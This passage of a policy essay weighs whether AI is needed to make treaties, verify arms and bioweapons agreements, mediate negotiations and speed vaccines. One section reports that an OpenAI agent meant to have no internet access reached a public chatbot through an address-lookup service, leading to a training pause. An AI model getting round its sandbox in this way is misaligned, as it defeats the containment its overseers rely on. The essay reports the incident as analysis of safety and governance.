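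The whale argument also counts against the treaty. A halt that covers every country and lasts for decades is a specific outcome too, and rival governments could fail to reach it in many ways. Advocates can answer that politics allows more second chances. Inspectors who find a secret cluster can shut it down before training finishes, whereas nobody may be able to correct a superintelligence that has already escaped. This is a principled reason for holding the two routes to different standards, but it applies only to cheating that is caught in time. MIRI's annotations count four countries that acquired nuclear weapons after staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty or leaving it, and say that a breakout to superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once".

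Yudkowsky and Soares give reasons for their special pessimism about superintelligence but less support for their hopes about governments. They write that humanity "has the ability to hit the brakes", which shows that a halt is possible but not that it is feasible. Still, people can support a halt without sharing their near-certainty about AI. Scher and colleagues consider a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, and many people who are fairly hopeful about engineering could agree.

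### Whether anything prevents an agreement

Grace, who had complained in 2022 about unequal standards of ambition, returned to the subject in April 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say that AI poses a huge risk, and she asked whether a mutual pause would really fail to happen if the four of them decided on one. China's leader would have to join, but she asked whether he would refuse to talk to them, was beyond reason or incentives, or wanted nothing they had. One of the four is a world team champion at Diplomacy, a board game about making and breaking alliances, but she did not think they were trying their hardest.

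Grace's questions don't show that a pause is feasible, and she said little about the American government, investors or other developers, all of whom could obstruct one. But pessimists who answer her questions have to say what the obstacle is, and some answers are better than others. The answer that a company loses ground to its rivals if it stops alone is no objection to a pause in which the rivals stop too. A better answer is that the heads of companies may find it hard to explain a long pause to investors who are paying for growth. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, wrote that OpenAI's operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion in a single quarter, and that some shareholders wanted it to catch up with Anthropic.

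OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of its work twice in 2026. After the attack on Hugging Face, it halted reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models practise tasks and receive rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason, early evidence that a forthcoming model called Astra might have reached the company's critical level of ability in cyberattacks. When OpenAI published that account on 18 August, its largest planned run was still on hold, and many other tasks were suspended until they met stricter security rules. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

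Despite those precautions, on 20 September an agent that was supposed to have no internet access found a way to send questions to a public chatbot through a service that looks up website addresses. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models and, as Kahn reported, said it would not resume training until it had confirmed the repair and made further attempts to break its own system. The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026).

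These halts count against both kinds of pessimist. A company under commercial pressure twice interrupted valuable work because it was worried about safety, so competition does not make restraint impossible. Yet the first set of repairs failed within about a month, which is evidence against expecting engineers to contain much stronger systems easily. Each halt lasted about two weeks or less, and OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to resume. Liu noted that outsiders could not confirm that the August safety work was complete, and that some suspected other laboratories would cite safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. A company that pauses to repair its safeguards expects to carry on afterwards, so the halts are weak evidence about whether it would accept a ban lasting decades.

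OpenAI has since asked for common rules. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which it published on 30 November, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI. Under their plan, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each agreed threshold. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) pointed out that the plan did not specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough to pass it. The plan would allow progress to continue under conditions, and MIRI would regard it as far too weak.

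Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, also spoke on 30 November. In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*, published by the UK Prime Minister's Office, Burnham promised to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The promise shows that a head of government thinks the subject worth some political effort. But the compact is still an aim, and the G20 has many more members than Lewis would want in the negotiations.

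The Chinese evidence bears more directly on his first condition. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. This makes it harder to argue that Chinese officials do not see the danger. They may still believe, as Lewis suspects, that they can manage it without stopping, or hope that such talk will slow the Americans.

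Advocates of a treaty can point to growing alarm and to brief restraint by one company, but rivals have yet to make a lasting agreement on AI that lets each check what the others are doing. Until they do, these advocates are relying on a kind of cooperation that nobody has demonstrated.

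## Whether AI can help states make and check agreements

A supporter of the necessity argument could reply that AI may help bring about some of the missing cooperation. It might help rival governments check on one another, so that each could sign an agreement without relying on the others' honesty, or help them find terms they could all accept. This reply is more modest than the claim that technology makes politics unnecessary, since governments would still have to negotiate, sign and comply. But it works only if governments will let AI do these jobs and then act on the results.

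### Five steps in checking an agreement

Verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement keep it. It takes five steps, and AI helps much more with some than with others.

| Step | What has to happen | What AI can add |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | Governments agree on what others may examine | Little directly, though they may object less to methods that keep inspectors out |
| Data | Governments file reports, or satellites, sensors and inspectors gather evidence | Help with filling in, translating and comparing reports |
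| Detection | Somebody notices what does not fit | A great deal, where data is plentiful |
| Judgement | Governments decide whether an oddity is a violation | Better analysis, which they may or may not believe |
| Response | Governments do something about a violation | Almost nothing |

Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* describes how detection could work without anyone entering a laboratory. An AI system would read the reports that governments file, in any language, and compare them with budgets, purchase notices, patents, scientific papers and public health data. It might flag a laboratory that abruptly stopped publishing, or one that began buying equipment for work on highly infectious germs. A human analyst would review each flag, and a government could then ask the other side to explain. People can already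 do all of this, but much more slowly.

False alarms limit what such a system can achieve. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10,000 laboratories could make a biological weapon and five are doing so. A system that flagged 95% of the guilty laboratories and only 1% of the innocent ones would raise about 105 alarms, of which 100 would be false. If better AI cut the rate of false alarms to 0.1%, about 15 alarms would remain, and a third of them would be real. There are no inspectors to investigate these alarms, but if there were, this large improvement would make their work manageable.

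Somebody would still have to judge the remaining alarms, which is unusually hard in biology. Fluegel (2025) points out in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the same equipment and methods can produce a medicine or a weapon. An observer may therefore see what a laboratory is doing without knowing its purpose. Some experts have come to believe true verification may be impossible. In 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant, while the Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Western governments knew of the outbreak within a year, but the argument over its cause lasted until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military was responsible.

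Responding to a suspected violation depends even more on politics. A state that suspects another of making biological weapons can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. Russia did so in 2022, accusing the United States of running a weapons programme in Ukrainian laboratories. Only China joined Russia in voting for an investigation, while three members voted against and ten abstained. Russia would probably not have withdrawn the accusation just because an AI system had found nothing wrong.

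### The Biological Weapons Convention

These laboratories come under the Biological Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1975. It had 190 parties by the end of 2025, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The parties promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but the convention has no inspectors and no agreed way to check whether they keep the promise. Fluegel calls it essentially a gentleman's agreement. The Soviet Union joined at the start and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

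Governments spent much of the 1990s negotiating a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to laboratories. The United States rejected it in July 2001. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that it would not make cheating easier to detect and would put military and commercial secrets at risk. An AI system that worked from published information could help with both problems, because it could search for cheating without sending foreigners into a drug company's laboratory.

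President Donald Trump appeared to take up that possibility on 23 September 2025, when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The United States had been unenthusiastic about verification for more than two decades, so this was a striking change, and Russia called the proposal "brilliant". Fluegel, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thought diplomats were wrong to concentrate on its technical weaknesses. He saw it as a political opening, because the chance to export American AI might keep a president who distrusts international bodies interested in one. On this view, AI would help mainly by giving a reluctant government a reason to take part.

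The White House published no plan to go with the speech, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed*, an account in The Trench by a specialist who has followed the convention's meetings for 29 years. The United States did invite other countries to join its initiative and held a lunchtime event in Geneva on 15 December 2025 to explain it. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions to be discussed.

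The main speaker was Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control. He suggested that AI could help governments complete their reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, detect and trace outbreaks, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification in his last paragraph, where he called for new thinking but did not mention AI. An audience member asked how anyone would establish that AI worked well enough for verification and keep people's confidence in it. The Trench reports that the speakers sidestepped the question. DiNanno's suggestions were sensible, but most of them would do much more to help a government supervise its own laboratories or prepare for an outbreak than to show whether a rival was cheating.

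The annual meeting of the convention's parties was supposed to last three days but closed on the day it opened. CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025) blames procedural objections by Russia, and notes that none of the dozen or so delegations that spoke gave the Russian position explicit support. The Trench writes that Russia had blocked the agenda. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records instead that the meeting adopted its agenda but could not agree on its programme of work or its rules of procedure. Either way, Russia, which had praised AI verification in September, prevented any substantive debate in December.

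An AI system would also be short of data. The convention asks its parties to report each year on their laboratories and related activities, and Georgetown Security Studies Review cites a count of 113 that did. Of these, 74 restricted their reports so that only governments could read them. A system that relied on public reports would cover 39 states, about a fifth of the parties, and would mostly flag the countries that disclose the most. It would flag rich countries disproportionately too, because they publish more about their science. A state could also mislead the system by feeding it false information.

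Governments could hand over the restricted reports, but they would first want to know who ran the system. Many would object if the United States or a single company controlled it. The Review proposes a voluntary one-year trial using public information and the reports already available. Any government the system flagged would have time to reply. The trial would be a cheap way to learn whether the alarms are useful, but it would not settle what happens when a government refuses to answer.

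In *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) found that nobody had yet used AI to support reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention. They called ideas for using AI in verification largely untested and in some cases politically contentious. They saw more immediate uses in laboratories, where AI can check records for discrepancies between inspections, and in export offices, where it can help classify sensitive goods. A government can adopt tools like these by itself.

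The parties have meanwhile been negotiating in the ordinary way. In 2022 they set up a working group to strengthen the convention, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) covers its penultimate session day by day. By the end of August 2026, with five working days left, delegates had agreed or provisionally agreed 93.5% of the text of their final report. That figure overstates how close they were to success, because it measures the length of the agreed passages and not the difficulty of the remaining ones. The group also decides by consensus, so governments can withdraw their support for every agreed paragraph if they do not accept the whole.

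The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, had set aside some of the most divisive subjects, including economic sanctions and whether later decisions would also need consensus, so that the rest could move forward. The United States raised questions about calling any verification measures "legally binding". NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) explains that delegates also remained divided over trade in biological materials and technology. Some wanted easier access for peaceful research, while others insisted on their right to refuse exports that might help someone make a weapon. States have held opposing views on this for decades, according to CBW Events.

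Even complete agreement would not have produced a verification system, because the draft that delegates discussed in December 2025 proposed a further working group to develop measures for checking compliance. The last session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end on 11 December. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reported that UN Secretary-General António Guterres, in a video message on the first day, urged delegates to reach consensus that week. If they succeed, a conference in 2027 can adopt their report, and negotiations about verification itself can begin.

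Because the convention is only one treaty, its history does not prove Lewis's claim that a new agreement on AI and biological weapons is unrealistic. But the negotiations have repeatedly stalled at consent, the first of the five steps, while AI is most useful in the third.

### Monitoring without an agreement

The nuclear test ban shows even more clearly that being able to detect violations well does not make states agree to a treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, would forbid all nuclear explosions. It can take effect only after 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing: those of the United States, China, Russia, India, Pakistan, North Korea, Israel, Iran and Egypt. Russia ratified the treaty but withdrew its ratification in 2023.

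The treaty's monitoring network already works, even though the treaty is not yet in force. More than 300 stations and laboratories around the world record tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air and traces of radioactive material. They detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was very small. Inspectors could visit a suspected test site to settle any doubt, but only once the treaty is in force.

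In 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratifying the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Some opponents said that other countries could test in secret without being caught, which was a reasonable concern when only a small part of the treaty's monitoring network had been built. In 2012 the US National Research Council concluded that monitoring had improved a good deal, but the Senate has not voted again. This suggests that doubts about detection may not have been the main obstacle.

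The network may still help deter nuclear tests without the treaty. North Korea is the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon in the first quarter of this century, and others may have held back partly because they expected the stations to detect a test. They also had other reasons, including large stocks of data from earlier tests, so it is hard to tell how much the monitoring contributed.

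New START had the opposite history. Its parties accepted thorough checks and later abandoned them. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each from 2018. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, and they exchanged thousands of notices about the movement and condition of their missiles. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In 2022 Russia refused to let them resume, and in 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement.

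The inspectors' methods had not failed. The two governments could already count missile silos from space, and AI would let them do so faster, but satellite images cannot show how many warheads are inside a missile. They had relied on inspectors' visits to check that, and either side could end the visits whenever relations became bad enough. A supporter who wants AI to preserve such agreements has to explain how it would keep two hostile governments willing to use it.

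### What satellites made possible

Arms control also provides the best evidence for the supporter's side. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. At the time, nobody could reliably tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake without inspecting the site. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, the Soviets offered three at most, and the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests.

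By 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union had satellites that could photograph each other's missile bases. That year they signed a treaty limiting missile defences and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers on land and in submarines. Each side would check compliance with its own satellites and other equipment, without inspectors, and promised not to interfere with the other side's equipment or hide weapons from it. Neither government would probably have accepted the limits without a way to check them, and the Soviet Union would not have let foreign inspectors into its bases. Satellites made acceptable an agreement that would previously have required too much trust.

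The reason can be put as a simple inequality. Let *B* be what a state gains if both sides restrain themselves, *p* the chance that its rival cheats, *d* the chance of catching the rival in time and *L* the loss if it does not. Let *I* be the cost of opening its own territory to checks. The state gains by signing if

*B* > *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *I*.

Suppose *B* is 10, *p* is 20% and *L* is 100. If the state has a 40% chance of catching its rival, the expected loss from cheating is 12, and it will refuse to sign even if the checks cost nothing. If the chance of catching the rival rises to 80%, the expected loss falls to 4, and the state will accept checks that cost it less than 6. It would accept satellites that cost it 1 but still reject inspectors whose visits exposed secrets worth 7. Better detection should also reduce *p*, since people cheat less when they expect to be caught.

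AI could change this calculation wherever it raises *d* without raising *I* much. It can search satellite photographs of a whole continent for new missile silos, or pick out a faint explosion from thousands of small earthquakes. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need a lot of power and cooling, so AI might help check the kind of agreement on computing clusters that MIRI wants. It will probably help less in biology, where a weapons programme can fit into an ordinary-looking building.

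The 1972 example also suggests how governments would prefer to use AI. The Americans and the Soviets each relied on their own satellites, so nobody had to design a system that both sides could trust. Each government could similarly run its own AI on evidence it had gathered. This is easier to arrange than Trump's proposal, but other governments have less reason to believe the result. In February 2003 the United States showed the Security Council genuine satellite photographs, which it interpreted as evidence of Iraqi chemical weapons that turned out not to exist.

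Satellites did not make the agreements of 1972 inevitable. The first successful American spy satellite returned its film in 1960, and the United States and the Soviet Union added thousands of nuclear weapons before they decided that limits would suit them both. Even then, they mainly limited what they could see. Satellites could count launchers but not warheads, so the interim agreement did not limit warheads, and both sides kept fitting more of them to each missile. An agreement designed around what AI can detect might leave a similar gap.

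### AI as a mediator

Governments can check an agreement only after they have made one, so some researchers have asked whether AI can help people reach agreement in the first place. The best-known experiments come from Google DeepMind, and Tessler, Bakker and colleagues reported them in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named their system the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people can reach agreement through free and rational discussion.

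The experiments involved 5,734 participants in Britain. Small groups, usually of about five people, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The procedure went like this:

1. Each participant wrote down an opinion in private.
2. A language model drafted many statements that the group as a whole might endorse.
3. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combined the predictions to choose a winner.
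4. The participants criticised the winning statement.
5. The system drafted new versions in the light of their criticisms, and the participants chose among them.

The researchers compared these statements with ones that human mediators wrote from the same material. Participants preferred the machine's version 56% of the time, and rated it clearer, more informative and less biased. Agreement within the groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the whole procedure. The revised statements gave weight to dissenters' views as well as the majority's. The team found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population.

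A preference of 56% is a modest lead, and the human mediators were paid participants with no professional training, so the experiment gives little evidence of whether the machine could match an experienced diplomat. Its main advantage may be speed, because it can produce and revise statements for hundreds of groups at once. The participants never talked to one another, so nobody was interrupted or intimidated, but they also built no relationship.

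Later trials have tested AI in less controlled settings. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county took part in an online consultation about the area's future. They submitted about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes on them. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used AI to sort and summarise the results. More than half of the ideas won the support of at least 80% of those who voted on them. This shows that people who argue about politics can still agree on a lot, but the participants were self-selected, and the AI organised their opinions without trying to change them.

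In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues tested AI on a task closer to diplomacy. They invited people from many countries to write instructions for AI negotiators, then ran more than 100,000 negotiations between these agents over issues such as product prices and contract terms. Agents that behaved warmly did better on the whole, largely because they reached a deal more often. Aggressive agents claimed a larger share when they reached one, but more of their negotiations failed. Human negotiators face the same trade-off between reaching a deal and claiming more of its value, so using AI did not remove it.

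There are reasons to doubt that such results would carry over to rival states. The British participants spoke for themselves and could change their minds on the spot, while diplomats act on instructions. At the Geneva talks in August 2026, Meyer repeatedly asked delegations why they could not accept in the full meeting what they had already accepted in informal consultations. Better drafting would have helped little if the objection came from their capitals. The British participants also had little to lose by endorsing a statement about the voting age, whereas a government that signs an arms treaty gives up weapons and bears the consequences if its rival cheats.

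Governments would also have more reason to mislead the mediator. The Habermas Machine works from what people say they want. A state can exaggerate its objections to pull the statement closer to its own position, and if every state does so, the system may miss terms that all of them would have accepted. A mediator that could detect this bluffing would be more useful, but it would need each government's true limits, and few governments would disclose those to a system built by a rival country's company.

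The decision rules also differ. The experiments counted a rise in average agreement as a success, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention's working group needs consensus, so a single government can block a text. If each of 190 governments has a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the rest, the chance that all of them accept it is 0.99¹⁹⁰, or about 15%. If AI helps to improve the draft until each government has a 99.9% chance of accepting, the chance of consensus rises to about 83%. A small improvement in drafting could therefore matter a great deal, provided that the objections are scattered and minor. But if one government has decided to refuse every text, better drafting cannot produce consensus.

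Negotiations face both practical problems and deliberate objections. In August the delegates in Geneva spent time on the word "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years. They checked earlier documents in all six official languages and found that only the English was ambiguous. AI could have found this in seconds. CBW Events also reports that many delegations usually have only one person available, so they could not follow five groups meeting at once. An AI assistant that summarised each group's discussion and compared drafts would help them considerably, and might make them less suspicious of texts written in their absence. But it would not make Russia drop an objection it had raised deliberately.

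A mediator can reveal an agreement that the parties would accept but have not noticed. This resembles the kind of advice that Posner and Vermeule find most satisfactory, which shows people an overlooked way to serve their own interests. If two states' minimum demands are incompatible, no such agreement exists until one state's interests or views change.

### The timing problem

If AI does make treaties much easier to negotiate and check, a supporter of the necessity argument cannot simply welcome this, because premise 2 is that political alternatives will not remove the danger in time. A treaty that diplomats negotiate with the help of AI is still a political alternative. If it would succeed, politics lacked a tool but was not hopeless.

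The supporter can reply that the tool is exactly what makes AI necessary. Whether that is right depends on how powerful the AI has to be. The Habermas Machine runs on Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind announced in 2022. Chinchilla has 70 billion adjustable numbers, called parameters, and learned from about 1.4 trillion fragments of text. By the usual rule of thumb, training such a model takes six operations for each parameter and fragment, which gives

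6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ operations.

That is below the 10²⁴ limit in the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, though a developer would need approval for a new run of that size. People could also keep using today's much stronger models. A halt on dangerous AI would therefore still allow the AI that has so far shown some ability to mediate, as well as software that translates laboratory reports or searches satellite photographs. If tools like these are enough, states have a less risky way to make and check agreements, and the necessity argument fails.

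A supporter might object that the safer tools exist only because companies were racing to build more capable ones. Chinchilla was among the strongest language models of its day, and DeepMind might never have trained it without the hope of much larger profits. This is a fair point about how today's systems came to exist, but it doesn't justify training far more powerful ones, because people can keep improving how they use existing models.

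The other possibility is that only very advanced AI could get governments to agree. It might find a bargain that human negotiators and weaker systems would miss, or detect a hidden laboratory from traces too faint for today's software. The necessity argument would then still hold, but it would need a reason to expect this. So far the hardest obstacles have been governments' refusals to admit inspectors, ratify a treaty or discuss one. A more intelligent system might overcome these refusals by persuading leaders to act against what they had thought were their interests. But a system that could do this reliably would itself be dangerous, because its owner could use it to win agreement to almost anything.

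Timing is tightest for an agreement about AI itself, which has to take effect before anyone builds the system it is meant to prevent. If AI that can help enough arrives in year *T*₁, negotiations take *N* years and AI that could escape control arrives in year *T*₂, the help comes in time only if

*T*₁ + *N* < *T*₂.

New START took about a year to negotiate and the test ban more than two, while the working group on biological weapons had four years to write recommendations. If an AI system that can help with agreements arrives two years before a dangerous one, a negotiation as fast as New START could finish in time, but one as slow as the other two could not. If the same system is both helpful and dangerous, states would have no time to negotiate with its help before the danger arrives.

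Governments would also have to trust the AI system that checked their compliance with an agreement. Many already keep their laboratory reports from the public, and would hesitate to let a foreign AI model of limited ability judge them. They would have even less reason to accept the judgement of a more capable model that its own makers might be unable to control.

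## Vaccines and the politics of using them

A vaccine requires much less of governments than an inspection system does, because it protects the person who receives it whether or not rival states trust each other. Sarewitz and Nelson chose vaccination as their model of a successful technological fix, so if the necessity argument works anywhere, it should work for vaccines. There is also a long record of what people have done with vaccines once they had them.

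### From design to injection

Researchers design a vaccine and test it, first on animals and then on people. A regulator approves it, factories make it, and governments decide who gets it first. People then accept it or refuse it. AI can obviously help with design, but how much time that saves depends on how long design takes. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and the American company Moderna had an authorised vaccine 342 days later:

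| Stage | Finished | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 13 January | 2 |
| Making the first doses and preparing a trial | 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials in people | 27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to its first results | 16 November | 112 |
| Final data and American authorisation | 18 December | 32 |

Moderna and its partners in the American government designed their Covid-19 vaccine in two days, so an AI that designed it instantly would have saved only those two days. They were so quick because scientists had spent years studying related coronaviruses and already knew which protein to copy. Design is hardly the obstacle for a new virus from a familiar family, and nobody needed advanced AI to do it.

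AI could save far more time where nobody knows what a vaccine should copy. The search for an HIV vaccine has gone on for about forty years without success. Researchers at Oxford have used AlphaFold to help work out the shape of a malaria protein that they hope to target. But AlphaFold is a narrow system, so their work is evidence for Marcus's view that specialised AI may be enough.

In June 2022, South Korea approved SKYCovione, a COVID-19 vaccine built around a protein that scientists at the University of Washington had designed on computers. The design worked, but most South Koreans had already had other vaccines by then, so few people wanted the new one. Its manufacturer suspended production within months.

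The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready for authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a new threat. The G7 governments endorsed the goal in 2021. Moderna's timetable suggests how hard this will be. Even if designing the vaccine, making the first doses and completing the final paperwork had taken no time, the human trials would still have taken 245 days. The large trial could not produce its first results until 95 of its roughly 30,000 volunteers had caught COVID-19, and a better design would not have made those infections happen sooner.

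AI could still shorten the trials somewhat, for example by predicting where the virus will spread next so that researchers can recruit volunteers there. Decisions made in advance would save more time. Governments can pay for prototype vaccines against each family of viruses, keep trial networks ready between epidemics, and let regulators rely on evidence from similar vaccines. They can also buy doses before anyone knows whether the vaccine works, as the United States did in 2020, so that factories start early. These measures take public money and a tolerance for waste, since most prototypes will never be used.

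### How many lives the COVID-19 vaccines saved

Watson, Barnsley and colleagues (2022), in *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination*, estimated how many deaths the vaccines prevented between 8 December 2020 and 8 December 2021. They fitted a model of how the virus spreads to the deaths in 185 countries and territories, excluding China, then ran it again without vaccines. Because many countries record deaths poorly, they relied mainly on excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. On that basis, they estimated that vaccination prevented 19.8 million deaths (95% credible interval 19.1 to 20.4 million), or 63% of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred. Their estimate using only officially reported COVID-19 deaths was 14.4 million.

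The narrow interval is misleading because it leaves out the largest uncertainty, which is how people would have behaved without vaccines. Watson and colleagues assumed that they would have behaved the same way, but many rich countries lifted restrictions *because* their people were vaccinated. Without vaccines, these countries would probably have kept schools and businesses closed for longer, and fewer people would have died than the model implies. Some of the benefit counted as lives saved was therefore freedom from restrictions.

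The benefit was also very unevenly spread. Vaccination prevented about 8 million deaths in high-income countries (66 per 10,000 people) and 180,000 in low-income ones (2.7 per 10,000). COVAX, an international scheme for supplying poorer countries, had aimed to vaccinate 20% of their people by the end of 2021. The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted 40% in every country. Watson and colleagues found that 41 countries missed the COVAX target and 96 missed the WHO target. They blame the shortfall mainly on supply, since some countries took a larger share of the doses and drug companies did not meet their contracts with COVAX. Some doses also arrived shortly before they expired, and in many countries people were reluctant to be vaccinated.

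*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) estimates what would have happened if countries had divided the same supply differently. In the most generous scenario, the 152 countries in the model pooled every dose from the start of 2021 and shared them according to how many people in each were still unvaccinated. That would have prevented 1.3 million deaths by the end of the year. Deaths would have fallen by 39% in low-income countries but risen by 22% in high-income ones, which would have had fewer doses. If the rich countries had made up for this by easing their restrictions more slowly, deaths worldwide would have fallen from 133 to 84 per 100,000 people, or about 3.6 million fewer deaths.

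| Comparison | Fewer deaths |
|---|---|
| Vaccines as countries actually used them, against no vaccines | 19.8 million |
| Every country also reaches WHO's 40% target | A further 0.6 million |
| Countries pool all doses from January 2021 | 1.3 million |
| Countries pool all doses and rich ones ease restrictions more slowly | About 3.6 million |

These estimates can't be added together because they measure the effects of different changes. Watson and colleagues modelled giving extra doses to countries that had too few, without taking any from others, whereas Moore and colleagues modelled redistributing a fixed supply. The sharing estimates are also less certain. For South Africa alone, the figures Moore and colleagues used for deaths by mid-2021 ranged from about 90,000 to 258,000. Their model assumed that poorer countries could have delivered the doses and that enough people would have accepted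 them. The largest estimate also depends on assuming that fewer infections would have delayed new variants. In the model, the Delta variant never appears if fewer than about 35% of the world's people have been infected.

These figures give the necessity argument considerable support. The vaccines prevented nearly 20 million deaths even though governments cooperated badly. Even the highest estimate of the additional deaths that better sharing would have prevented is less than a fifth of that number. The vaccines were therefore well worth having even without international solidarity.

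But the 19.8 million deaths averted depended on both the invention of vaccines and their adoption. Governments had bought and distributed nearly all of the more than five billion doses that people in the countries studied had received. Countries failed to cooperate with each other, but most governments that could get doses were eager to give them to their own citizens. Vaccinating its own people helped a government at home, whereas full sharing would have meant more deaths or a longer lockdown in a rich country. That difference in incentives justifies more hope for a vaccine than for a treaty on sharing it.

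Poor cooperation led to between half a million and a few million avoidable deaths, a heavy loss even if it is small beside the number of lives the vaccine saved. An AI-designed vaccine would probably follow the same pattern, saving many lives wherever governments had the money and the wish to protect their own people, and fewer elsewhere.

### Governments that change their minds

The emergency made adoption unusually easy, but support for the technology later faded in some places. On 5 August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said it was winding down its development of mRNA vaccines, the type Moderna had made. The decision affected 22 projects worth nearly $500 million. Three months earlier the department had revoked a contract of nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine, according to The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine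 contracts*.

The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections" such as COVID-19 and flu. He promised to move the money to other types, including vaccines made from whole viruses. Protection against catching COVID-19 does fade, and new variants evade it. But protection against death mattered most, and Watson and colleagues attributed some of the greater benefit per dose in richer countries to those countries' better access to mRNA vaccines. Paul Offit, director of the Vaccine Education Center at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, called the decision "just wrong", according to the medical publication AJMC.

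HHS let some projects near completion continue and did not touch other uses of mRNA, and private companies could still fund their own work. Still, the cancellations matter more for AI than their cost suggests. A manufacturer can make a new mRNA vaccine mostly by changing its genetic sequence, so a vaccine designed by computer can be produced unusually quickly. The American government had helped pay for this technology, but five years later it withdrew from developing it further, and AI researchers could not have prevented that by producing better designs.

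Measles shows that adoption can also weaken decades after a vaccine has succeeded. Doctors have had a measles vaccine since 1963. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* estimates that measles vaccination prevented 93.7 million deaths between 1974 and 2024, about three-fifths of the deaths prevented by all the vaccines it covers. A country has eliminated measles when the virus no longer spreads there continuously, even if travellers still bring it in.

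On 17 November 2026 the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) announced that the United States, Mexico and Bolivia had lost their measles elimination status. Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026) explains that the same strain had circulated in each country without interruption for at least 12 months. Canada had lost its status a year earlier. PAHO had confirmed 58,213 cases and 82 deaths in the Americas by 13 November, according to 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026).

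The United States had more than 5,400 measles cases in 2026, and states reported 10 deaths. Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026) adds that the share of children vaccinated by kindergarten had fallen to 92.4%. PBS News' *U.S. and Mexico officially lose measles-elimination status* (2026) reports that the virus spread mostly among unvaccinated people. PAHO wants 95% of people in every community to have both doses, and a national average can hide towns or schools well below that level.

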